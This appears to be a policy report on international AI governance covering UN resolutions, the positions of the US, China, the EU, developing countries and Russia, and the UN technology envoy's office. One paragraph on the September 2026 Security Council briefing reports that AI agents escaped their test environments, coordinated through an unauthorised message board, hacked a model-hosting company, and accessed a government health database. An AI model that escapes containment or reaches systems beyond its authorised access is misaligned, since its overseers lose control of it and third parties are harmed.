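Most of the texts leave out military AI without saying how to distinguish it from civilian AI. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, objected in *UN*, its response to resolution 78/265, that no standard exists for telling the two apart, especially when a system has both uses. For example, the same model can summarise documents for a tax office and for an army. ARTICLE 19 also argued that demands for safety should apply to military systems at least as much as to civilian ones.

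### What a government could do under "safe"

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a frontier model, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who downloaded them could run the model and try to remove its safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies. The company's tests suggest a small chance that the model would give someone useful help in making a biological weapon. But the model would also be free to universities and small firms in countries that cannot afford to train one. Could a government that had accepted each text let the company go ahead?

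Under the OECD principles, the government has to consider terrorists' use of the model, because such misuse is foreseeable. It can then decide that a small risk is reasonable given the benefits. The 2024 revision makes that decision harder to defend, because it added that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm, which is impossible for copies on strangers' computers. The government would have to rely on the qualifier "as appropriate".

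UNESCO's wording is stricter. It asks that unwanted harms be prevented and eliminated throughout a system's life, and its safety principle makes no exception for reasonable risks. Releasing a system with a known chance of helping someone carry out a biological attack is hard to reconcile with this wording. However, states apply the recommendation voluntarily, so a government that went ahead with such a release would face criticism but no legal penalty.

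In resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly encouraged the testing of AI systems before deployment, in line with each country's priorities and circumstances. The company has tested its model, and the resolution does not specify a result the model must achieve. The Assembly also encouraged research on how open-source systems could help narrow the gap between countries. Resolution 78/311 and the Global Digital Compact would make the release even easier to defend, because widening access is central to the resolution and the Compact encourages access to open models.

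A party to the Council of Europe convention would have the most to do. It would need measures to identify, document and reduce risks to human rights, and to require testing before first use where appropriate. A biological attack threatens the right to life, so the party's risk assessment should cover it. But the party can choose how to deal with private companies. No article sets a level of risk at which it must stop a release, so it could approve this one after a documented assessment.

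For a WAICO member, the release would serve one of the organisation's functions, encouraging an open-source ecosystem. Members also intend to address AI risks together, but Magliveras reports no test or limit that would apply to the release.

A government could therefore approve the release under six of the texts. Only UNESCO's would pose a real problem, and the government could ignore it without penalty. A neighbouring government could forbid the same release by citing several of the same texts, including UNESCO's wording on harm, the OECD's on decommissioning and the convention's duty to assess whether some uses need a ban.

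The word still has some meaning. A government that let the company publish without any testing or any thought about misuse would struggle to defend that decision under most of the texts. The texts nearly agree on a minimum procedure, in which someone looks for the risks and people remain responsible for the result. But they share no view of how much risk is too much, a question that regulators of frontier AI cannot avoid.

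### Whether common wording leads to common rules

There is decent evidence that shared wording helps negotiators. In June 2019 G20 leaders, including those of China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's, a month after the OECD adopted them. The Council of Europe's negotiators later reused the OECD's definition of an AI system, changing little more than a "can" to a "may". The Global Digital Compact repeats resolution 78/265's list of stages in an AI system's life, from pre-design to decommissioning. Copying an accepted phrase gives negotiators less to argue about. A government that has accepted a paragraph on human rights may also find it awkward to oppose the same paragraph elsewhere.

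The less hopeful explanation is that governments accepted these words because the words committed them to very little. Raustiala and Victor described similarly broad wording in the talks on plant genes. The disagreement comes back when someone has to draft a rule with consequences. Chip exporters and importers can both accept "on mutually agreed terms" in a resolution, but the phrase would not settle whether a particular export ban was allowed.

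The Council of Europe's convention is the best test so far, because its negotiators had to turn principles into legal duties. They started with a lot of shared language and produced a treaty, though it allows leeway on private companies and exempts national security. Most of these governments already had similar human rights commitments. Talks that included China and Russia would start with less in common and probably end with more exemptions or a narrower subject.

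So common wording is useful for drafting, but it is weak evidence that states will accept a rule. More declarations of principle would probably add little. Jobin and colleagues had already urged moving from writing principles to putting them into practice, while warning that harmonisation should leave room for different moral views. The Bennett School favours cooperation in specific domains, which can begin before states fully agree on broad principles. In the case of the model weights, two governments could agree on how to test for biological risks without agreeing on what "safe" means. They might still disagree about whether the same test result justifies blocking the release.

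## What do the main groups of states want?

Governments that accept the same principles often want different things from AI governance, and they now talk about AI much more than they used to. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. A speech shows what a government wants others to hear, so it helps to compare it with what that government signs, sells and regulates at home.

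### The United States

In 2024 the United States introduced resolution 78/265 on AI at the United Nations. The US ambassador to the UN, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, described it as an attempt to build international consensus on a shared approach, according to the Dumas Clarion (2024). That December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke at a Security Council meeting on AI that the United States had called. He praised AI's use in finding new medicines and warned that repressive governments were using AI surveillance against journalists, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*.

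The Trump administration reversed this policy. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's approving summary, *Kratsios On AI*. A year later President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also promised to watch the technology closely.

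The administration instead offers other countries the "American AI stack", the chips, data centres, models and applications that American companies sell, and wants them to build on it. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists several kinds of help that Kratsios announced at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The Commerce Department would include partner countries' own AI companies in export packages, the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers, and the Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank for countries that struggle to adopt AI. Kratsios also warned that developing countries were falling behind. Many of those countries make the same complaint at the UN, although they usually ask for a say in the rules as well as for products.

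In June 2026 the administration presented the Declaration on AI Opportunity for other governments to sign. The official text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, states the signatories' "desire" for an approach to AI that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation. They also want to base AI's future on trusted collaboration, economic security and fair competition. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reported that India was among the 35 signatories.

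Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, calls the thinking behind the declaration "innovation sovereignty", meaning that a country is sovereign if it can contribute to the next breakthrough. Helberg contrasts this with digital sovereignty, which Helberg describes, in remarks quoted by Prokerala, as the belief that a country should control every layer of the supply chain within its own borders. Helberg argues that countries pursuing digital sovereignty would spend enormous sums copying existing technology, and would do better to specialise, with one partner supplying minerals, for example, and another research or manufacturing.

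The economic part of this argument is fairly strong, because very few countries could afford to make advanced chips and train frontier models. But it largely leaves out the problem of dependence. A country that specialises in minerals still needs someone to sell it chips, and the United States already restricts exports of the most advanced ones. Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies* notes that many European governments see domestic capacity as essential for this reason.

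American interests explain most of the US position. American companies lead in frontier AI, so international limits would affect them first, and every country that builds on their products becomes a long-term customer. But the administration does not object to all rules. Export controls are a strict form of regulation, and the government's standards agency, NIST, is working on standards for AI agents. In September 2026, the United States also made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. The administration seems to accept rules that it writes itself or negotiates with a few governments, and to oppose those that a universal body might apply to the United States.

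Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, supports the American approach in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but warns that its aims will suffer if partners see no clear benefits. Bean has found few tangible results so far.

### China

China wants AI to be governed mainly through the UN, with more help for developing countries and fewer restrictions on trade in technology. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, called for equal rights to develop AI, a larger voice for developing countries, and UN discussions on a new international institution to govern AI. It also supported risk-based testing and human control of AI. It opposed "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. The United States had imposed sweeping controls on exports of advanced chips to China a year earlier.

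China's action plan of July 2025 was more practical. It covered computing infrastructure, open-source communities, common standards, risk testing and sharing information about threats. China also used it to support the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, a month before the General Assembly created them. The Xiong'an Vision followed in October 2026.

China's message has changed little. On 24 November 2026 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Fu also opposed using a technological advantage to interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

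These principles suit China. A norm against technological barriers would help it argue for access to chips. China's good relations with developing countries count for more in the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, than in a group of rich democracies. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of strong models, so China's support for open source helps spread Chinese products.

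Critics think the main purpose is influence. Bean describes Pax Silica as partly a way to prevent China and Russia from dominating these technologies, and worries that countries without a good alternative may choose less secure AI. Others object to the emphasis on sovereignty because it makes a government's use of AI at home harder to criticise. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported.

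The critics are probably right that China expects to gain influence. Its offer still has some value to a country that can't afford to train a model, and the American export programme has a similar purpose. China's position on the UN is more clearly inconsistent, because it wants the UN to be the main channel but founded WAICO outside it. Chinese officials present the two as complementary. Xinhua reported that Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South. Any state can join, which makes WAICO more open than most of the groups that China criticises.

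China also cares about the risks of AI, not just development. It regulates AI companies closely, and its ambassador warned at that 2023 meeting that AI must not become a "runaway horse".

### The European Union and its allies

The EU wants governments to limit AI according to the harm it could do to people's safety and rights. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU.

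The EU has commercial reasons to want similar rules elsewhere. European companies have to follow the AI Act, and they would lose less business to foreign rivals if those rivals faced the same duties. Europe also has few leading AI developers, so its large market and its laws give it more influence over frontier AI than its own models do.

Several European governments want to go further internationally. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway (which is not an EU member) launched a call for control of frontier models. They asked for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards, and urged states to explore a new international institution. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support at the launch. The United Kingdom plans to make AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency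 and wants a single set of global principles and standards.

Japan and South Korea share many of these aims but put less weight on binding rules. At the General Assembly, Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, pointed to the voluntary Hiroshima process and offered to host a summit. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, talked mostly about inequality and proposed a global AI hub that would bring together international organisations, development banks, companies and universities.

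Europeans want to control AI, catch up in building it and stay close to the United States, but these aims conflict. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. In June 2026 it adopted a package of measures on technological sovereignty, including a new law to strengthen chip supply chains, and shortly afterwards it signed the US-led Pax Silica declaration. The Commission argues that international cooperation will contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty. That may be true for chips, which no country makes alone. It is harder to see how Italy can reconcile the AI Act, which applies there, with the AI Opportunity statement, which it signed the same month, according to Decode39.

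France has similarly mixed aims. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that France intended to compete to build frontier models. He also wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses without depending on a few private companies.

### Developing countries

The G77 and China, the UN negotiating group of more than 130 developing countries, usually asks for technology transfer, finance, capacity-building and an equal part in making rules. The September speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix collected mostly match these requests. The prime ministers of Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both warned, in almost the same words, that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Bangladesh asked for affordable technology and training. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supported a proposed capacity-building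 fund and the Global Dialogue.

Access to AI and a say in its rules are separate demands. A company could provide cheap AI services to a country whose government had no influence over how they worked. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, focused on the rules, arguing that every state should have a chance to shape them because AI will affect every state.

Some African governments can bargain with minerals as well as votes. The Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including its cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, linked Africa's mineral wealth to its claim to a role in writing AI rules. Both countries want to do more than export ore, so they have an interest in the supply-chain projects that the United States and China offer.

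The group is far from united on how strict the rules should be:

- Nigeria rejected an approach that starts from risk. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima said, delivering the president's speech.
- Brazil wants tighter control of large technology companies. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused a few of them of running a race without ethical limits and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel.
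- Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".
- Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating AI in advance and promised limited liability for companies that use AI agents.

Turkey, which is outside the G77, called for a UN convention on AI, a more ambitious legal proposal than most European leaders have made.

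India wants to use foreign partnerships without giving up its own technology. It signed both Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity statement, yet in September its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem and develop its own models. His position is close to the digital sovereignty that Helberg criticises. India can probably maintain both positions despite the contradiction, because the American texts do not stop it from building models at home.

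Kenya has kept its options open by working in several groups at once. It is a founder of both the safety institute network and WAICO. In September it also joined the EU, Brazil, India and Barbados in signing a declaration that supports multilateral cooperation and UN reform, though the declaration was not specifically about AI.

These differences make it hard for developing countries to negotiate as a bloc on anything beyond access and representation. A country with its own AI companies may want open export markets, while one without reliable electricity may care more about finance. Some of their demands also conflict. Strict duties on foreign developers could protect a country's citizens, but might also lead developers to launch their products there later or not at all.

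### Russia

Russia wants rules that do not exclude it, and easier access to technology. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that the countries supporting the Russian draft on AI governance in November 2026 did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future, according to the state outlet Sputnik (*Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative*, 2026). He complained that Western countries had opposed the draft on various pretexts, particularly when negotiators discussed technology sharing and development aid.

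Many developing countries share these concerns, but Russia has its own reasons for raising them. Western sanctions and export controls have limited its access to advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A UN norm favouring technology sharing would give Russia another argument against those controls but would not remove them.

Russia also wants states to keep control of the process. At the Security Council in September 2026, its representative argued that each state should decide on its own AI controls, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua. An intergovernmental process would give companies and campaign groups a smaller role. Two months later, Russia took its own draft to a divided vote, which seems inconsistent with its demand for consensus.

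### The Security Council briefing of 23 September 2026

States presented these positions at a Security Council briefing on frontier AI. The Council has 15 members and can make decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but this briefing was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control.

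France held the Council's rotating presidency that month and called the meeting to establish that these risks were a matter of international security. It argued that AI makes specialist knowledge of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, and that people can use this knowledge for good or harm. Liberia agreed that the subject fell within the Council's remit and said the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising a defence, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported.

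Two recent incidents made the subject urgent, and the Center on International Cooperation describes both as part of the background to the meeting. The UN's Scientific Panel had just described how a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

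The Council first heard from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Their requests overlapped a good deal, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted fast reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and proposed ways for states to verify commitments.

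Clément Delangue, head of the American company Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their AI agents did. But he worried most about an imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he recommended more open-source AI as a remedy. China also champions open source, so on this point he was closer to China than to some of his American competitors.

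Kratsios told the UN Security Council that worries about control did not justify a pause or a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council ...*). Kratsios added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share AI's benefits. The Center on International Cooperation also quotes Kratsios as warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That warning does not rule out dialogue itself, and it probably does not rule out exchanging information about incidents.

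Fu Cong's view of the UN was almost the opposite. Xinhua reported that Fu called AI the common wealth of humanity and wanted a global governance framework with broad support. But much of the speech was about trade. Fu said every country had the right to choose its own AI products, and that "small circles" in technology would divide technical standards and make systems incompatible. On safety, Fu asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, as well as action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. Fu also wanted humans to keep making the final decisions in military uses of AI.

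Other members wanted different kinds of control. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked states to write common rules within the UN and compared AI with nuclear technology in the 1940s. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, stressed transparency from companies and preparation for AI accidents, and preferred to pursue common standards through the G20. Liberia warned against both too much and too little regulation. *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Dar also wanted guardrails, but in UN forums that include every country, because he thought a few companies or governments should not decide how to manage risks that everyone bears.

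Russia supported human control of AI but left each state to decide how to ensure it. Russia was therefore closer to the United States than to France on who should decide, although Russia and the United States justify national control very differently.

American opposition is enough to block any binding Council decision on frontier AI for now. The other speeches still matter for less formal agreements, because China, France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan all wanted some form of cooperation on safety. The American and Chinese governments had also already found incidents narrow enough to discuss directly with each other.

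### Why safety against development is too simple

States' positions on AI governance cut across the division people often describe between rich countries that worry about safety and poorer ones that want development. The United States, the leading AI power, is one of the strongest opponents of new limits. Brazil and Turkey want more regulation than it does, while Nigeria is wary of regulation. Rival powers, including Russia, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, whose seven pillars include both secure AI and wider access to AI resources, as MeriTalk reported.

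Governments disagree about how tightly to control AI and, separately, about who should decide. For example, Pakistan and Finland could both support testing a frontier model before its release. But Pakistan would also want to know who ran the tests, and whether a poor result would keep the model from everyone or only from countries outside a trusted group.

Some policies serve both safety and development. A government needs skilled people and computing power to test a foreign model for itself, so building this capacity can make a country safer as well as richer. Other policies, such as publishing a frontier model's weights, involve a trade-off between the two.

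| | Safety | Development | Human rights | The UN's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Prefers national measures and narrow deals on incidents | Exports American technology to partners | Led the 2024 resolution, with its human rights wording; now stresses freedom to innovate | Accepts dialogue, rejects governance |
| **China** | Wants national regulation, emergency response and action against misuse | Promotes open models and training; opposes technology barriers | Stresses sovereignty and equal development | Main channel, with WAICO alongside |
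| **EU and allies** | Want testing and common standards, but differ on binding rules | Want their own capacity and American partnerships | Central to EU rules | Support a UN role but also use smaller groups |
| **Developing countries** | Divided; some want strict rules and others fear exclusion | Want computing power, skills, finance and technology transfer | Accept UN wording; often stress equal access | Most want every state to have a say |
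| **Russia** | Wants human control through national rules | Wants technology sharing | Accepted the 2024 wording; stresses control by states | Wants intergovernmental talks based on consensus |
| **Where they overlap** | Support for human control; some interest in cooperation on incidents | Wider use of AI | Common wording in resolution 78/265 | Willingness to discuss AI there |
| **Where they conflict** | How strict limits should be, and who sets them | Export controls and terms of access | How far rights should limit a state's own use of AI | Whether a universal body should make rules |

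## How did the UN get a role, and what can its technology envoy do?

The UN's current role in AI governance grew largely out of work that Secretary-General Guterres started. He asked groups of experts for proposals, and governments then negotiated weaker versions of those proposals. His technology envoy has worked on most of this since 2022 but has had no vote on any of it.

### The digital roadmap and the envoy's post

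In 2018 Guterres set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, a founder of Alibaba. According to ICANNWiki's *Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, the panel's June 2019 report recommended an envoy who would identify new problems with technology, bring different groups together and advise the UN's leaders. Guterres responded in 2020 with a Road Map for Digital Cooperation, which covered internet access, human rights online and AI. He also said he would appoint an envoy.

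Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, a senior UN official, was acting envoy until Guterres appointed Amandeep Singh Gill in June 2022. Gill is a former Indian diplomat who had chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons. He had also been executive director of the 2018 panel, according to the World Economic Forum's *Amandeep Singh Gill*, and that panel had recommended the envoy post.

### The Advisory Body's seven proposals

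Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries, including the United States and China, and served in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas, then a Spanish minister for digital policy, and James Manyika, a Google executive, co-chaired the body. Gill was a member, and his office provided the secretariat.

The members discussed an international agency for AI but did not recommend creating one yet. Their final report instead made seven recommendations, all more modest. One was a scientific panel similar to those on climate change and atomic radiation, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Action on some of the others came only in July 2026, when Guterres announced several initiatives that Hickok and colleagues list.

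| Recommendation | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | States agreed to it in the Global Digital Compact and created it in 2025 |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | States created a dialogue that meets once a year, for up to two days |
| AI standards exchange | States only urged standards bodies to cooperate; the ITU and its partners later launched a database of standards |
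| Capacity development network | Guterres announced a network in July 2026 |
| Global fund for AI | States asked for a report on voluntary funding; Guterres announced a fund in July 2026 |
| Global AI data framework | States set up a working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | States expanded the envoy's office, which covers all digital technology |

Governments did not openly reject any of the seven proposals, but they moved fastest on those that needed little new money. One of the experts, Gill, also had an interest in one of the results, since he belonged to the group that proposed an AI office and now leads the office that states created.

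UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body launched its final report. Negotiators could already draw on the body's interim report from the previous December. In the Compact, members called for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. They also asked Guterres to propose ways to fund AI capacity-building voluntarily and a plan to make the envoy's office permanent. But they left open who would choose the Panel's experts and whether the Dialogue would produce an agreed text.

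### Negotiating resolution 79/325

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on these questions, which began in January 2025. Their ambassadors issued five drafts before the General Assembly adopted a sixth version as resolution 79/325. Summaries by CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy, show how much the proposals changed. The first is *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025).

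| Version, 2025 | Who chooses the Panel? | What follows from the Dialogue? |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts, and the Assembly elects a 40-member advisory committee | A summary by the co-chairs |
| First revision, 15 May | An independent committee appoints 40 experts | A declaration for the Assembly to adopt |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names, and the Assembly appoints them | A chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Compact |
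| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two experts of one nationality | A separate resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, but the limit applies to employers or other affiliations, not nationality | A negotiated declaration, to inform the 2027 review |
| Final text, 26 August | The same, with both limits | "Common understandings", to inform the 2027 review |

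The first revision of the draft resolution would have given governments the most permanent structure. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), it proposed a Plenary on AI, a new body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year. Governments and the Secretary-General would each have chosen half of the committee that appointed the Panel. The ambassadors dropped both ideas less than three weeks later.

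Their new draft satisfied neither campaign groups nor the G77 and China. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called it a "clear regression" because it gave states more control over appointments and reduced other groups' part in the Dialogue. The G77 and China could not support it either, but they wanted states to have the main role and developing countries to get more help. The third revision moved towards their position by adding open-source AI, high-performance computing and a longer passage on capacity-building.

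On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the two ambassadors, sent out the fourth revision under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. The text changed again before it was adopted almost six weeks later, so at least one government probably objected.

The most important late change was to the Dialogue's outcome. The fourth revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), provided for "intergovernmental negotiations" on a declaration. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for "intergovernmental consultations" on common understandings, led by the co-chairs of the second Dialogue. Diplomats usually negotiate a text line by line. Consultations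 can produce a much looser result, which makes it easier for a reluctant government to take part.

The G77 and China joined the consensus but said they had not given up their main demands, which the Group of 77 (2025) listed as capacity-building, a meaningful role in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity for both bodies. They did best on nominations, since the Secretary-General has to give "due consideration" to governments' candidates. They got no guaranteed funding, and the Assembly can reconsider the terms of both bodies in the session starting in September 2027. The EU had put more weight on the Panel's scientific independence. On this point, the adopted text requires experts to disclose conflicts of interest, which the second revision had only encouraged.

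The United States let the AI resolution pass without a vote. At the same meeting, it demanded a recorded vote on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Since it was willing to vote alone that day, its decision not to demand a vote on AI suggests that it could tolerate a panel and a dialogue with no power to make rules.

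### What the envoy does

On 1 January 2025 the envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). Gill still leads it, now as Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The office advises the UN's leaders on technology and follows up on the Global Digital Compact, but much of its work is bringing people together. According to UN ODET's *News and Resources*, the office ran a Digital Cooperation Day for governments and companies during the Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, and hosted events at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

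The office also writes reports to bring subjects to governments' attention. *Mind the AI Divide*, which it published with the International Labour Organization in August 2024, examined how AI affects labour markets and the demand for skills. But diplomats still write the resolutions, and the envoy had no power, for instance, to settle the argument over the Panel's members.

Running a secretariat gives the office a less visible kind of influence. Its staff supported the Advisory Body, which met in Geneva and Singapore in 2024. A secretariat prepares a group's papers and agendas, so it can affect what the group spends time on, although the members approve the result.

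Gill can also talk to rival groups, which few officials can do. In September 2024 he and the OECD's deputy secretary-general, Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen, announced that the UN and the OECD would cooperate more closely on AI. On 18 July 2026, two days after states founded WAICO in Shanghai, Gill was in the city for a high-level meeting on AI governance. But an envoy has no chips, money or market access to offer in return for a concession, so he depends on governments that already want a compromise.

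Inside the UN, ODET tries to stop agencies from duplicating one another's work. Its most practical project on AI may be the AI Governance for Humanity Lab, which it opened in Valencia in May 2026. The lab compares how countries govern AI and looks for ways to make their rules work together. If regulators use its results, the lab could help countries develop shared practices.

### Little money and no authority

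Gill cannot vote in the General Assembly or order a company to reveal how it tests a model. He cannot give orders to the ITU or UNESCO either, because each has its own member states, budget and elected head. Both agencies worked on AI before his appointment and have reasons to protect their role.

The rivalry appears mainly in arguments over who hosts and staffs new work. The first draft of resolution 79/325 assigned ODET, the ITU and UNESCO to support the Panel and the Dialogue. The second revision removed all three names, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The final text mentions only the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which the ITU and UNESCO lead. Governments therefore avoided making the envoy's office the automatic host of the UN's new AI bodies.

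They also gave it very little money. In December 2024 the Secretariat asked for $8.5 million for 2025 to carry out the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement that includes the Compact. About $3.3 million of this was for the Compact, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future* (2024). The request included ten new posts for ODET and the conversion of six posts from voluntary funding to permanent UN posts.

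The UN's budget advisory committee supported the six conversions but opposed all ten new posts. It wanted a clearer account of what the office would do, and the Assembly's budget committee followed its advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, reports that the Assembly approved $2.9 million for the whole Pact. Even the full request for the Compact would have been less than 0.1% of the UN's $3.72 billion regular budget for 2025.

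Guterres originally planned to increase ODET's funding for 2026. But the UN's finances got worse, and in September 2025 he proposed cutting the regular budget by 15.1% and its posts by 18.8%, according to IISD's *UN Revises 2026 Programme Budget Estimates* (2025). A few weeks earlier, the Assembly had told him to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources". It also invited governments, companies and foundations to donate, and required their donations to be made public. Donations could help poorer countries' delegates attend, but they would also make the UN's AI work depend partly on donors with an interest in the result.

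### Is digital policy moving to New York?

Much of the UN's older work on digital technology takes place in Geneva, where the ITU has its headquarters. The Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting for governments, companies, engineers and campaigners, moves from country to country. Critics worry that the Compact and the envoy's office are moving these discussions to New York, where diplomats have more control and technical experts have less. In July 2024 Vint Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and other internet pioneers warned Guterres and Gill in an open letter that some proposals for the Compact could make internet governance more centralised.

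The first draft of resolution 79/325 revived the concern. *Zero Draft for the GDC Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI* (2025), an observer's post on an ICANN mailing list, noted that the resolution would create a new forum, separate from the Internet Governance Forum, with a first meeting in New York. The UN's budget advisory committee had raised a similar problem about ODET, and asked for a full map of the UN's existing coordination bodies, to avoid overlap, and for a presence in the regions.

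The UN responds that someone has to connect all these bodies. A United Nations budget report from December 2024 describes ODET as a "small, strategic office" and an "honest broker" that gives smaller delegations a first place to go for help. This argument is reasonable, because a small country may have one diplomat who covers technology along with several other subjects and can't follow the ITU, UNESCO and a dozen other forums.

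The critics have a stronger case about the forums than about the office. The office got none of the ten new posts it requested, so it is unlikely to take over the ITU's work. But ministers have limited time, and a new meeting in New York could draw them away from places where engineers and campaigners have more influence. Governments partly addressed this concern by alternating the Dialogue between New York and Geneva and holding the first one in Geneva, alongside the ITU's AI for Good conference.

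### Who will replace Guterres?

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and in early December the UN still had not chosen his successor. The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general after the Security Council recommends a candidate, which takes at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council's tenth informal secret ballot failed on 30 November, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade agency, led with 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, including one from a permanent member.

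The UN Charter has no rule for a vacancy, and no Secretary-General has ever left without a replacement. Governments could extend Guterres's term or choose an acting leader. Daniel Safran-Hon, a former UN official, thinks that if they did neither, the UN could keep meeting but could not make senior appointments or "do the budget" (The Straits Times, *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls*, 2026).

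The envoy reports to the Secretary-General, who also chooses him, so a new Secretary-General could keep Gill, replace him or give the office different priorities. If Gill left while the Secretary-General's post was vacant, his own post might stay empty. An acting leader could probably keep the office running but would have little authority to raise money for it.

The Panel and the Dialogue are better protected from a change of Secretary-General than the fund and the other initiatives that Guterres announced in July. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's members for three years, and the Assembly's president names the Dialogue's co-chairs. The fund and the other initiatives rely more on a Secretary-General who will ask governments and companies to support them. The next Secretary-General would also have to decide how hard to push Guterres's November call for a global framework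 within a year.

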